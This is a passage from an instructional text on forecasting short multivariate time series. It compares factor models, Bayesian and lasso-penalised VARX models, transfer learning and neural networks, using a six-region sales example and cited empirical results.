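Gap-filling lets a forecaster use series that start late or end early. Of Stock and Watson's 215 series, 66 were incomplete, and forecasts that used them were usually more accurate 6 and 12 months ahead than forecasts from the 149 complete series. The state-space form also suits data that arrive in stages. *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* (Danov, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) combines official monthly indicators with digital transaction data in a dynamic factor model and updates the estimate of quarterly growth with each release.

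### Adding outside drivers

The simplest way to use an outside driver is to add it to the forecasting regression as another predictor. A factor-augmented VAR, or FAVAR, instead models the factors and some observed variables together in one small VAR. With two lags of one factor, an interest rate and a fuel price, it has three equations with six slopes each, 18 in all. The model also forecasts the drivers and allows for feedback from sales to the interest rate.

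If the drivers are exogenous, they can enter the factor's equation directly:

fₜ = φ₁fₜ₋₁ + φ₂fₜ₋₂ + G₀xₜ + G₁xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

where xₜ holds the two drivers, and G₀ and G₁ have two coefficients each. The equation has six coefficients, but it forces each driver to affect the regions in proportion to their loadings. In the earlier two-region VARX, a one-point rise in fuel price growth lowered sales growth by 0.1 in North and 0.2 in South. A one-factor model can reproduce this only if South's loading is twice North's. Giving every region its own response to the current value of both drivers removes the restriction and adds 12 coefficients.

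Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2021), in *Bridging Factor and Sparse Models*, regress each series on the observed drivers and then extract factors from the residuals. Their basic method assumes that the drivers and the factors are uncorrelated. If demand is a factor and the interest rate rises when demand is strong, the interest rate's coefficient will pick up part of demand's effect.

A model can also keep the full VAR and add factors to it. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) does this with 20 quarterly US series, so that the factors capture same-quarter movements that the lags miss. Adding factors this way does not reduce the number of lag coefficients, and the model relies on a prior to control them.

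### Counting the parameters

With standardised data, a one-factor model of the running example has 6 loadings, 1 autoregressive coefficient and 6 noise variances, for a total of 13 parameters. The count excludes the variance of the factor's shocks because the forecaster can fix the factor's scale.

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One factor, AR(1) | 13 |
| One factor, AR(1), one lagged loading per region | 19 |
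| Two factors, VAR(1) | 21 |
| One factor, AR(12) | 24 |
| VARX(2, 1), coefficients only | 102 |

The comparison with the VARX is slightly unfair because its 102 coefficients include 6 constants and 24 responses to the drivers, which the factor models in the table lack. A VAR(2) without these terms has 72 coefficients and 21 error variances and covariances, for a comparable total of 93 parameters. This is still seven times as many as in the smallest factor model.

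Extending the factor's autoregression from one lag to twelve adds only 11 parameters, whereas a VARX with twelve lags has no unique least-squares solution on 60 months. Each set of lagged loadings adds six parameters, so it is worth including only when there is reason to expect some regions to react late.

### Why six series measure a factor badly

The small parameter count hides the model's main weakness, which is that the forecaster never observes the factor. If it accounts for a share ρ of the variance of every series, and the noise is independent, the share of the estimated factor's variance that comes from the true factor is

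Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With six series and ρ = 0.4, this is 0.80, so 20% of the estimate's variance is noise. With ρ = 0.2, 40% is noise. In a panel of 128 series, the size of FRED-MD, these shares would be 1% and 3%.

The noise makes the estimated factor a weaker predictor than the true factor. If the true factor explained 30% of the variance of next month's sales and the noise were unrelated to those sales, the estimate would explain 24% with ρ = 0.4 and 18% with ρ = 0.2. More months of data would not change these percentages.

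Principal components need both a large number of series, N, and a large number of months, T, as Stock and Watson explain in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002). If the loadings were known, the forecaster could estimate each month's factors by regressing that month's N values on the loadings, and the noise would average out as N grew. If the factors were known, regressing each series on them over the T months would give its loadings. In practice, both the factors and the loadings have to be estimated.

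Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, showed that the average squared error of the estimated factors shrinks in inverse proportion to the smaller of N and T. In the running example, the smaller is N = 6, and it would still be 6 with fifty years of data.

Published simulations don't cover a panel this small. Stock and Watson's smallest had 50 series. They scored each forecast by how close it was to the one made with the true factors, where 1 is a perfect match. With 50 series and 50 months, the score was 0.93 for two factors and 0.82 for five. With 25 months, the scores were 0.90 and 0.65. A short record is therefore a moderate handicap when there are few factors and many series.

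The running example has the opposite shape, so the remedy is to look for more series. The company might add sales of its other products, web searches and regional retail figures. If 24 more series had the same link to the factor as the existing ones, and independent noise, the noise share at ρ = 0.4 would fall from 20% to 5%. The panel would then have half as many series as months, and the forecasting regression would be no larger than before.

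### Choosing the number of factors

Bai and Ng's criteria work like the AIC and BIC, by adding a penalty for each factor to a measure of fit. One of them is

IC(k) = ln V(k) + k × ((N + T)/(NT)) × ln(min(N, T))

where V(k) is the average squared residual with k factors. Bai and Ng prove that criteria of this kind find the right number when N and T are both large.

The table applies this criterion to the running example, where the penalty is 0.33 per factor. Suppose the data come from a one-factor model with ρ = 0.4, and the six sample eigenvalues are 3.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. In theory the last five are all 0.6, but sampling error in 60 months of data would typically spread them about this much.

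| Factors | Share of variance left over | IC | Eigenvalue divided by the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.36 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 35% | −0.39 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 23% | −0.47 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 13% | −0.70 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5% | −1.35 | 1.7 |

The criterion selects the model with the lowest score, which has five factors, or as many as the forecaster allows. The AIC fails on long VARXs for the same reason. In factor models, the failure begins as the number of factors approaches the number of series.

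*Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors* (Ahn and Horenstein, 2013) chooses the number of factors at which the ratio of adjacent eigenvalues is largest, which correctly gives one factor here. *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) relies on the largest eigenvalues due to noise clustering around one value in a large panel, even when the noise is correlated across series. A panel of six series has too few eigenvalues to form a clear cluster.

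Some forecasters add factors until the factors explain a set share of the variance. Hiraki and colleagues use three because they explain more than 70%. Their factors match a familiar grouping into activity, prices and monetary policy, so the choice is reasonable for their data. In the table above, the same threshold would also give three factors, but two of them would be pure noise.

Using too many or too few factors can make forecasts much worse. In Stock and Watson's simulations with 50 series, 25 months and two true factors, the criterion with the lightest penalty selected too many when up to ten were allowed, and the forecast score fell from 0.90 to 0.28. With five true factors and 50 months, the criterion in the table selected too few, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.52. A forecaster with six series should start with one factor and add a second only if there is an economic reason.

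### When more series make the factor worse

*Are more data always better for factor analysis?* (Boivin and Ng, 2006) shows that adding series to a panel can produce factors that forecast less well, which tends to happen when the series-specific errors are correlated.

Suppose the company adds five more series to the running example, all of them alternative measures of sales in North that share North's noise completely. Six of the eleven series are now copies of one another, so the principal components estimate includes North's movements as if they were common to the whole panel. With ρ = 0.4, the true factor's share of the estimate falls from 80% to 57%, even though the panel has almost doubled in size.

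The main danger is a block of near-duplicate series, such as ten overlapping price indexes or the same sales reported by value and by volume. Unrelated series do less harm because their noise averages out. In Stock and Watson's simulations with 333 series and 100 months, making a quarter of the series irrelevant had little effect on forecasts when there were five factors.

Boivin and Ng also tested forecasts with 147 US series. Factors from as few as 40 prescreened series often did as well as or better than factors from all 147. For a short panel, one or two good measures of each kind of activity are enough.

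### Loadings that shift

Even with well-chosen series, the loadings may change. A region may become more sensitive to national demand when a rival opens there. Small changes that differ from region to region have little effect on forecasts in a large panel. In Stock and Watson's simulations with 250 series and 100 months, random drift in the loadings lowered the forecast score from 0.96 to 0.93, and drift twice as large lowered it to 0.89. Their theory does not cover shifts in the loadings that affect many series at once.

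A break that affects many series also distorts the estimated number of factors. If all the loadings change after month 30, a single factor looks like two, one active only in months 1 to 30 and the other only afterwards. A selection criterion may choose both, and each has only 30 months of data.

Forecasters often respond by using only recent months. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* analyses how many to keep. If the window covers the last R of T months, the avoidable part of the squared forecast error is roughly of the size

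1/R + 1/N + R²/T²

ignoring constants. The first term is estimation error and the last is the bias from old months whose coefficients have since drifted. The middle term comes from measuring the factor, and no choice of window can reduce it. With six series it is 0.17, while 1/R is only 0.02 with all 60 months and 0.04 with 26.

The method first estimates the factor, the loadings and the regression coefficients on a long pilot window, letting the loadings and coefficients change steadily over time. It then makes a reference forecast based on the coefficients at the end of the sample. Finally, it makes a forecast from each candidate window and picks the window whose forecast is closest to the reference.

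The simulations used one persistent factor, 100 to 600 months and 100 to 300 series, with 1,000 samples per setting. The benchmark was a forecast from the full sample. The table gives relative RMSFEs for 100 months and 100 series with independent noise, next to those of an older method that treats the estimated factors as observed.

| Coefficients | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.02 | 1.01 |
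| Sudden break halfway | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Steady change | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The gains are large because the simulated changes are large. In the sudden break, the average loading rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the factor's effect on the target triples, and the constant rises from 1 to 5. Few forecasters would use the full sample after such an obvious break. When nothing changed, choosing a window made forecasts 2% worse here and 4% worse when the noise was correlated across series.

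With 60 months, the study's rules would set a minimum window of 26 months and compare pilot windows on the last 15 months. The theory also assumes that the window is short relative to the number of series, which is impossible with only six series. Using all 60 months is therefore the sensible default in the running example, unless a known event gives a date at which to cut the sample.

### Factors that miss the target

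Principal components capture the movements that account for the most variance in the panel, and these may not be the ones that help to forecast the target. In Stock and Watson's data, the first factor mainly reflected output and employment and explained 14% of the panel's variance. Used alone, it did not forecast industrial production twelve months ahead better than an autoregression did. The second factor explained only 9% of the variance, mainly in interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, but adding it lowered the relative RMSFE from 1.01 to 0.74.

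This is also the second way extra series can hurt, according to Boivin and Ng. A factor that forecasts well may be dominant in a small panel and minor in a larger one. If the company adds twenty national retail series to its six regions, the main factor will describe national retailing, and a forecaster who keeps only one factor may lose product-specific movement.

The movements that factors leave out can also help forecasts. Fan and colleagues compare predicting a series from the other series, from the factors, or from the factors together with the movements in the other series that the factors don't explain. If all the quantities were known, the third approach could never be worse than the other two. In their forecasts of US economic series, a method that combined factors with a lasso regression on these series-specific movements clearly beat principal-component regression.

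Suppose a region's forecasting equation is fitted to 60 months of data and contains the factor and the region's own last value. Adding last month's series-specific movements from the other five regions, without any penalty, raises the error multiplier from 1.05 to 1.16, so these predictors would have to remove about 9% of the remaining variance to break even. If one region is known to lead the others, adding its movements alone might remove that much with only one extra coefficient.

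## Shrinkage of large VARX models

Dropping the other regions and drivers, or compressing them into a factor, loses information when many of them each help a little. Nicholson and colleagues cite the economist Robert Litterman's view that useful information in macroeconomic data is scattered in small pieces, and that theory gives little guidance on where to find it. If he is right, it makes sense to use shrinkage, which keeps every series and driver but pulls their estimated coefficients towards a simple model, usually one in which each series depends only on its own past.

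Suppose ten coefficients on other regions' past sales are each truly 0.1, the predictors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and each least squares estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Dropping all ten predictors adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 to the expected squared forecast error. Estimating the coefficients by least squares adds 10 × 0.14² = 0.20. Multiplying every least squares estimate by 0.34 adds only 0.07, because this reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it introduces.

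### The Minnesota prior

The multiplier can come from a prior, a probability distribution that the forecaster assigns to each coefficient before looking at the data. Litterman developed the best-known prior in Minnesota in the late 1970s, and later extended it with Thomas Doan and Christopher Sims. This prior gives each coefficient a normal distribution. For series in levels, the mean is 1 for a series' own first lag and 0 for every other coefficient, so the simple model is a random walk. For growth rates, forecasters usually set all the means to 0.

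The spread (standard deviation) of the prior for the coefficient on lag l of series j in the equation for series i is

own lags (j = i): λ₁ / lᵈ

cross lags (j ≠ i): λ₁λ₂σᵢ / (σⱼlᵈ)

where:

- λ₁ is the overall tightness. A smaller value pulls everything harder towards the prior means.
- λ₂, between 0 and 1, shrinks the effects of other series more than a series' own past.
- d sets how fast the spread narrows at longer lags.
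- σᵢ and σⱼ are the typical errors when an autoregression forecasts each series alone. Their ratio adjusts for units.

Suppose λ₁ = 0.2, λ₂ = 0.5 and d = 1, and the typical error is 2 points for North's sales growth and 4 points for West's. In North's equation, the coefficient on North's own first lag has a prior spread of 0.2, and the coefficient on West's first lag has a prior spread of 0.2 × 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.05. At the second lag, both spreads are half as large.

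When the predictors are uncorrelated, the updated estimate (the posterior mean) is a weighted average:

posterior mean = w × least squares estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = v²/(v² + s²)

where v is the prior spread and s is the standard error of the least squares estimate. Suppose least squares gives 0.50 for North's own lag, with a standard error of 0.14. Then w = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0196) = 0.67, and the posterior mean is 0.34. For West's lag, suppose the estimate is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.07. Then w = 0.34 and the posterior mean is 0.05. With 800 months of data, the weight on the estimate for West would be about 0.87, so the prior matters much less in a long sample.

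With correlated predictors, the posterior means for one equation come from a single matrix formula:

b̄ = (V⁻¹ + ZᵀZ/σᵢ²)⁻¹ (V⁻¹m + Zᵀy/σᵢ²)

Here m is the vector of prior means, V is the diagonal matrix of prior variances, Z contains the predictors, and y contains the target. Adding V⁻¹ gives the formula a unique solution even when there are more coefficients than months. A VARX with twelve lags and 77 coefficients per equation can therefore be estimated from 60 months of data, although the prior will largely determine the coefficients on the long lags.

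Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison by Robertson and Tallman in which a VAR with a Minnesota prior forecast better than an unrestricted VAR, single-series models and traditional simultaneous-equation models. They also point out two weaknesses. The original prior treats the errors of different series as uncorrelated, and the forecaster has to choose several settings.

### Choosing the tightness

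Forecasters often choose λ₁ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data when it averages over all the coefficient values the prior allows. A very loose prior allows many coefficient values that would predict the data badly, which lowers the average. A very tight prior rules out effects that are really there. The marginal likelihood can also be written as a product of one-month-ahead forecasts:

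p(y₁, …, y_T | λ) = p(y₁ | λ) × p(y₂ | y₁, λ) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, λ)

It therefore rewards settings that would have forecast each month well from earlier months, not a close fit for its own sake.

As a simplified case, suppose the six equations give 60 cross-lag estimates, all on the same scale and with a standard error of 0.14. If the prior spread is v, the estimates should vary around zero with variance v² + 0.14², or v² + 0.0196. The marginal likelihood is highest when this variance equals the average squared estimate. If that average is 0.0296, then v² = 0.01 and v = 0.1. If it is 0.0196 or less, sampling noise alone can explain the variation in the estimates, and the marginal likelihood is highest at v = 0.

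Even with 60 independent estimates, the average square would typically be off by about 18%, so the method could easily choose a spread of 0.07 or 0.12. For true coefficients of 0.1, either choice would raise their estimation error by less than 10%, so a roughly correct tightness is good enough with 60 months of data.

### Shrinking the outside drivers

Forecasters traditionally give constants and exogenous variables a very loose prior, which leaves their coefficients close to the least squares estimates. This does little harm in a long sample, but in the running example, four unshrunk coefficients on the drivers would raise the expected squared error by about 8%, so it is better to shrink them too.

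A simple approach is to give the drivers their own tightness. Paulin and Elvira (2026) use such a VARX as a benchmark in *Scalable estimation of VARMA models*, with separate prior spreads for own lags, cross lags and exogenous terms. Nicholson and colleagues instead add the drivers as extra series in a larger Bayesian VAR, and choose the tightness based on the model's forecast errors for the targets alone. That model can also forecast the drivers, but each driver adds an equation.

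The prior mean for a driver's coefficient need not be zero. If earlier studies suggest that a one-point rise in fuel price growth lowers sales growth by about 0.2 points, the forecaster can shrink that coefficient towards −0.2.

### Lasso and group penalties

The Minnesota prior shrinks coefficients but almost never makes them exactly zero. The lasso sets many of them to zero by adding a penalty on their absolute sizes to the sum of squared errors. When the predictors are uncorrelated, it moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by a fixed threshold, and estimates smaller than the threshold in absolute value become zero. With a threshold of 0.1, estimates of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.08 become 0.40, 0.05 and 0.

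Whether the normal prior or the lasso forecasts better depends on how the true effects are distributed. The table gives the squared forecast error that ten cross-lag coefficients add, again with standard errors of 0.14. The normal prior uses the best spread for each case, and the lasso uses a threshold of 0.21.

| True effects | Normal prior | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
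| One is 0.32, nine are zero | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| One is 0.6, nine are zero | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The lasso has a large advantage only when one or two effects are strong, for example when one port city clearly leads the other regions. The normal prior is better when all the regions influence one another slightly.

Nicholson and colleagues' VARX-L method applies penalties of this kind to a whole VARX. It minimises

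sum of squared errors + λ × (penalty on the target lags + penalty on the driver lags)

after standardising every series, because one λ applies to all the coefficients. The basic version is the lasso. The others use a group penalty, which depends on the square root of the sum of squares of a group's coefficients, so a whole group stays in the model or drops out together. The main versions are:

- **Lag groups:** all the target coefficients at one lag form a group, and so do all the responses to one driver at one lag. Nicholson and colleagues recommend this when the series are closely related, such as unemployment rates by state.
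- **Own/other groups:** at each lag, the coefficients on the series' own past form one group and the cross-series coefficients form another. In the running example, these groups have 6 and 30 members, with weights of √6 and √30 to adjust for their sizes.
- **Sparse groups:** an additional lasso penalty can set single coefficients to zero inside a group that stays in the model.
- **Targets first:** a driver can enter an equation at a given lag only if the targets also enter at that lag.

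λ is chosen by rolling validation. For each of about ten values of λ, the forecast origin moves through the second third of the data, with an expanding window. The value with the lowest squared error is then used to forecast the final third. In the running example, the choice would rest on 20 forecasts per series, from models fitted to 20 to 39 months of data.

### The macroeconomic test of VARX-L

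In one application, Nicholson and colleagues forecast 20 quarterly US series with 20 others as drivers, using 195 quarters of data and four lags. Each equation had 160 coefficients besides the constant. In another, they forecast four Canadian series with 20 US series as drivers, using 191 quarters of data. The table gives mean squared errors one and four quarters ahead, relative to those of the historical average.

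| Method | US, 1 quarter | US, 4 quarters | Canada, 1 quarter | Canada, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own/other groups | 0.777 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.914 |
| Sparse lag groups | 0.821 | 0.970 | 0.827 | 0.913 |
| Basic lasso | 0.806 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.919 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.941 | 0.977 | 1.006 | 0.975 |
| VARX, lags chosen by BIC | 0.946 | 1.160 | 0.879 | 1.094 |
| VARX, lags chosen by AIC | 5.022 | 7.836 | 1.368 | 1.774 |
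| Factor model | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.903 | 1.015 |

The best US result, 0.777, equals a relative RMSFE of 0.88. Shrinkage made the large VARX usable, since the version with lags chosen by the AIC had five times the squared error of the historical average. The gains were much smaller a year ahead.

Without the US series as drivers, the sparse lag-group model scored 0.851 one quarter ahead and 0.962 four quarters ahead on the Canadian data. Including them cut the squared error by about 3% and 5%, respectively. The BIC never selected any US series.

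Several choices may make VARX-L look better than it would in the running example. The samples are more than three times as long as the running example's. The comparison has no AR(1), so it doesn't show that the large model beats forecasting each series from its own past. The factor model keeps enough factors to explain 95% of the variance, which is probably far too many. The Bayesian VAR has only one tightness setting, so it can't use a separate λ₂ to shrink cross lags harder.

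Treating each variable's own lags separately may have mattered more than sparsity (setting many coefficients to zero) in the forecasts of Nicholson and colleagues. They conclude that sparsity is crucial because most of their models beat the Bayesian VAR. But their best US model for forecasts one quarter ahead set only 30% of its coefficients to zero, while the basic lasso set 91% to zero and did slightly worse. In a larger test with 40 targets and 128 drivers, the Bayesian VAR had the second-lowest error four quarters ahead.

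VARX-L can also shrink towards a random walk instead of zero, so a forecaster can use trending series without differencing them. On the 20 US series in levels, the version with own/other groups had 0.82 times the squared error of a random walk when forecasting one quarter ahead. The Bayesian VAR, also shrunk towards a random walk, had 1.35 times the random walk's squared error.

### Cutting off long lags

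A plain lasso may keep lag 5 and drop lags 1 to 4, which is rarely plausible. The paper on interpretable VARs by Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues uses a hierarchical penalty in which a lag can enter only if all the shorter lags do. For one series' coefficients a₁ to aₚ on its own past, the penalty is

‖(a₁, …, aₚ)‖ + ‖(a₂, …, aₚ)‖ + … + ‖aₚ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The last coefficient appears in every term, so it costs the most. For example, coefficients of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 have a penalty of 0.41 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.51. Moving the 0.1 from lag 2 to lag 3 raises the penalty to 0.61.

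A hierarchical lag penalty selects a maximum lag from the data for each equation, or for each pair of series, so the forecaster doesn't have to set one lag length for the whole system. The Minnesota prior applies a milder version of this idea by shrinking coefficients more strongly at longer lags. The hierarchical penalty suits seasonal data poorly, because a model can include lag 12 only if it also includes lags 1 to 11. In a 60-month panel, it is better to remove the seasonal pattern before fitting the model.

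### Are the true effects sparse?

Recent evidence on sparsity is mixed. Paulin and Elvira mainly study the VARMA, a VAR that also includes past forecast errors, but they compare it with several kinds of shrunken VAR. The table gives one-step-ahead mean squared errors on three datasets. For the retail data, all the models in the table also used prices as an exogenous variable.

| Method | Weekly retail sales (12 series) | Hourly weather (11 series) | Hourly ozone (12 series) |
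|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAR or VARX | 0.536 | 0.303 | 0.258 |
| Bayesian VAR or VARX | 0.634 | 0.278 | 0.196 |
| Separate single-series ARMA models | 0.600 | 0.289 | 0.216 |
| Best VARMA | 0.444 | 0.275 | 0.190 |

The sparse model was the weakest multivariate model on weather and ozone, and on ozone it did worse than repeating the last value. Paulin and Elvira argue that ozone levels depend on many small links between stations and hours, so setting coefficients to zero discards useful information. They add that part of the gap may come from how the sparse software estimates its models, and that a sparse method would probably do better on a limited sample from a sparse process.

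The weather and ozone models had three years of hourly data, about 26,000 observations. That is enough to estimate hundreds of small effects accurately, so these results are weak evidence about forecasting with 60 months of data.

The retail data are closer to a short panel, with 299 weeks for estimation. On these data, the sparse VARX's squared error was 15% lower than the Bayesian VARX's. The sparse VARX used four lags and the Bayesian VARX used one. Paulin and Elvira attribute the need for more lags to differencing, which creates patterns that a short autoregression misses. A forecaster who differences monthly sales may have the same problem, and should allow a few extra own lags with shrinkage. All the models received the actual future prices, so their errors would be larger in real use.

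In their shorter simulated samples, with ten series and 200 observations, the sparse method's squared error was 26% above that of the best possible forecast when the links between series were weak and 33% above when they were strong. A dense least squares method, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps them all, was 41% and 45% above. A dense method that also modelled the correlations between the series' errors was 10% and 11% above. Modelling these correlations therefore mattered more than sparsity.

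In *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series*, Dunson (2026) studies which series remain linked within the same quarter after a VAR removes the effects of the past. He uses 100 US series, with 100 quarters for estimation and 20 for testing. The graphical lasso sets many of these direct links to zero. Dunson's model instead explains the links through a few common factors without forcing any of them to zero.

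Each test hid 30 of the 100 series and predicted them from the other 70 in the same quarter. Dunson's model had a mean squared error of 0.563, against 0.592 for a VAR with the graphical lasso, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With 29 series, the graphical lasso had a slightly lower error (0.560 against 0.573). In simulations without any factor structure, the graphical lasso recovered the links more accurately at every sample size.

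These tests resemble estimating sales for a region that has not reported yet, and they don't measure forecasts of later months. They show how hard it is to tell a sparse structure from a factor structure when there are as many series as observations. Dunson also had to restrict the VAR itself, because with 29 series most draws from the unrestricted model had unstable coefficients. He limited the coefficient matrix to rank three, so past values affect current ones only through three combinations of the series.

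In the running example, I would start with a Minnesota prior that shrinks cross lags strongly, since its losses are modest when a few effects dominate. A lasso is worth adding if we have good reason to expect one region to lead the others.

### Borrowing from similar panels

The prior can also come from data on a similar panel. Suppose the company has sold an older product in the same regions for 200 months, and West's lag has a coefficient of 0.12 in North's equation for that product. Using 0.12 instead of zero as the prior mean, with the same spread of 0.05, raises the posterior mean for the new product from 0.05 to 0.34 × 0.15 + 0.66 × 0.12 = 0.13. But if the two products behave differently, the older data will bias the forecast.

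Using data from related problems in this way is called transfer learning. Lin, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Improving time series estimation and prediction via transfer learning*, apply it to 20 quarterly series for Japan, which overlap for only 87 quarters. The same series for nine other countries cover between 91 and 216 quarters. A VAR with four lags has 1,600 coefficients, which the method compresses in two steps:

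1. It uses the nine countries to learn a few shared patterns: which combinations of series are predictable, which combinations predict them, and how the effects are spread over the lags.
2. It fits Japan's VAR using these patterns, which leaves 30 main numbers to estimate. A penalty allows the coefficients to depart from the shared patterns where Japan's data support it.

Over the last 20 quarters, the method's RMSFE was 4.84, compared with 5.09 for a sparse VAR fitted to Japan alone and 135.4 for an unrestricted VAR. Forcing all the countries to share exactly the same patterns gave 5.19, slightly worse than the sparse VAR.

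The 5% gain over the sparse VAR is small and may overstate the benefit, because Lin and colleagues learned the shared patterns from the full datasets, which include quarters that a forecaster could not have seen at the time. They also did not include a single-series benchmark.

Other methods relax the assumption that the panels behave alike. *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Reduced Rank Time Series Models* (2025) also uses data from related panels, but models each coefficient table as the sum of a low-rank table and a sparse one. *Joint Learning of Panel VAR Models with Low Rank and Sparse Structure* (Xu and Michailidis, 2025) estimates all the panels together, giving each its own weights on a shared low-rank table, plus a few departures of its own. For ten products, each a panel of six regions, separate VARs with one lag would have 360 lag coefficients. The shared table has at most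 36 numbers and the weights add 60, before any departures.

### German construction prices

*Forecasting Office Building Price Indices in Germany Using Regularized VARX Models* (Passek and Nübel, 2025) uses VARX-L to forecast 35 quarterly price indices for parts of office buildings up to a year ahead. Most of the indices start in 1968 and have 230 observations, but some are shorter, and the shortest starts in 2005 and has 82. Passek and Nübel left out a 36th index with only 18 observations.

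By their count, a VARX with all 36 indices, four lags and a few exogenous variables would have 153 coefficients per equation and need at least 158 observations for least squares. The shortest index they kept has about half that many observations, so some form of shrinkage was necessary.

The benchmark was a separate small VARX for each index, which modelled the index together with GDP, consumer prices and a three-month interest rate. The large shrunken model forecast more accurately. This is encouraging for shrinkage, but the models also used different information. The large model could use the prices of related building work, which may predict an index better than GDP does.

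The benchmark also left out error-correction models, which are natural alternatives because building prices tend to rise together over the long run. Passek and Nübel review US studies in which such models, using producer prices or crude oil, forecast better than seasonal ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Their review also covers a study of 20 US cities by Choi, Ryu and Shahandashti, in which no method was best in every city. They recommend multivariate models where a local leading indicator exists, and a simple ARIMA model elsewhere.

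## Neural networks and pretrained forecasters

Neural networks usually have many more coefficients than even a large VARX, so they need more information from outside a short panel. There is little evidence that a network trained only on the short panel can beat linear models. A network pretrained on other data has few or no new coefficients to estimate, and the evidence that it can beat linear models is stronger but mixed.

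### What a network estimates

A recurrent neural network processes the panel one month at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the past:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

ŷₜ₊₁ = Vhₜ + c

In the running example, xₜ holds the month's six target values and two drivers. W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and tanh is a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the forecast errors. Without tanh, this would be a linear state-space model with no noise terms. With 16 numbers in the hidden state, the first equation has 400 weights and constants and the second has 102. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds three gates that control how much of the past to keep, which quadruples the number of weights and constants in the first equation.

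A transformer takes a weighted average of past months, with weights that depend on the data. It scores each past month's relevance to the forecast, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Three months with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training estimates the tables that produce the scores, so the weights can differ between forecasts, whereas a VARX always gives last month the same coefficient. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, compare this to a regression with time-varying coefficients.

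The table compares the size of these models for one-month-ahead forecasts in the running example, which has 360 target values.

| Model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| AR(1) for each region | 12 |
| VARX(2, 1) | 102 |
| Simple recurrent network, 16 hidden numbers | 502 |
| LSTM, 16 hidden numbers | 1,702 |
| Small one-layer transformer, width 32 | about 9,000 |

These counts overstate the risk somewhat, because forecasters rarely train a network until it fits the data perfectly. They usually stop when its errors on held-out months begin to rise. This keeps many weights near their small starting values, much as shrinkage would. But holding out 12 of the 60 months leaves only 48 for training, and errors over 12 months are a noisy guide to when to stop.

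Networks are attractive mainly because they can fit nonlinear patterns. Suppose only very high fuel prices affect sales. A linear VARX would spread this effect over all months, while a network could learn the threshold. But if prices were that high in only five of the 60 months, the network would have to learn both the threshold and the size of the effect from those five months. A forecaster who suspects such a threshold can instead add one term to a linear model.

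### Training on the short record alone

One way to train a network on a small sample is to create artificial data. In *Inflation Forecasting* (2025), researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology did this for LSTMs that forecast US inflation. They used the moving block bootstrap, which draws blocks of consecutive months at random and joins them into new series. They also tried LSTMs whose predictors were selected by a lasso or built from principal components.

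The LSTMs tended to forecast less accurately than a lasso regression, an autoregression and a seasonal ARIMA model. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitting and unstable training. Their data covered 768 months, so a network would probably do worse on the 60 months in the running example. Results are more mixed in other studies they review. For example, neural networks had clear advantages over linear models for Turkish inflation, but LSTMs did not beat seasonal ARIMA or a Bayesian VAR in the euro area.

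The bootstrap cannot add information that the record does not contain. Sixty months contain only 49 blocks of 12 consecutive months. If the interest rate rose once in those five years, every artificial series with a rate rise repeats that one episode. Training on many such series may make the network's forecasts more stable, but it gives no new evidence about how sales respond to interest rates.

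*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) compared a VAR with three newer forecasting models on different amounts of data. DLinear is a linear model that treats trend and seasonal movements separately. TiDE and TSMixer are neural networks built from simple layers without attention. Two datasets were simulations, one of loan applicants (seven variables) and one of a pendulum (two variables). The third was census data for 50 high-income countries over 32 years. The table gives mean absolute errors, and "best possible" is the error of a forecaster who knows the true equations.

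| Data | Training observations | Steps ahead | Best possible | VAR | DLinear | TiDE | TSMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Loans | 100 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Loans | 500 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.135 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 10 | 0.399 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Census | 50 countries × 32 years | 1 | – | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
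| Census | 50 countries × 32 years | 5 | – | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The VAR did best or tied for best except in the five-year census forecasts, where TiDE's error was about 18% lower. But Beretta generated both simulated datasets from VARs, so the VAR had the right form, and on the census data he set some of its coefficients to zero using an assumed causal graph. The networks also had an advantage in the simulations, which provided at least 100 extra observations for choosing their settings and when to stop training. A 60-month panel has no observations to spare for this.

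Even the VAR forecast poorly with little data. With 100 observations, its ten-step error on the loan data was almost four times the best possible, and with 500 it was close to the best possible. TiDE and TSMixer barely improved with the extra data, so a shortage of data probably wasn't their main problem. The training settings may not have suited them.

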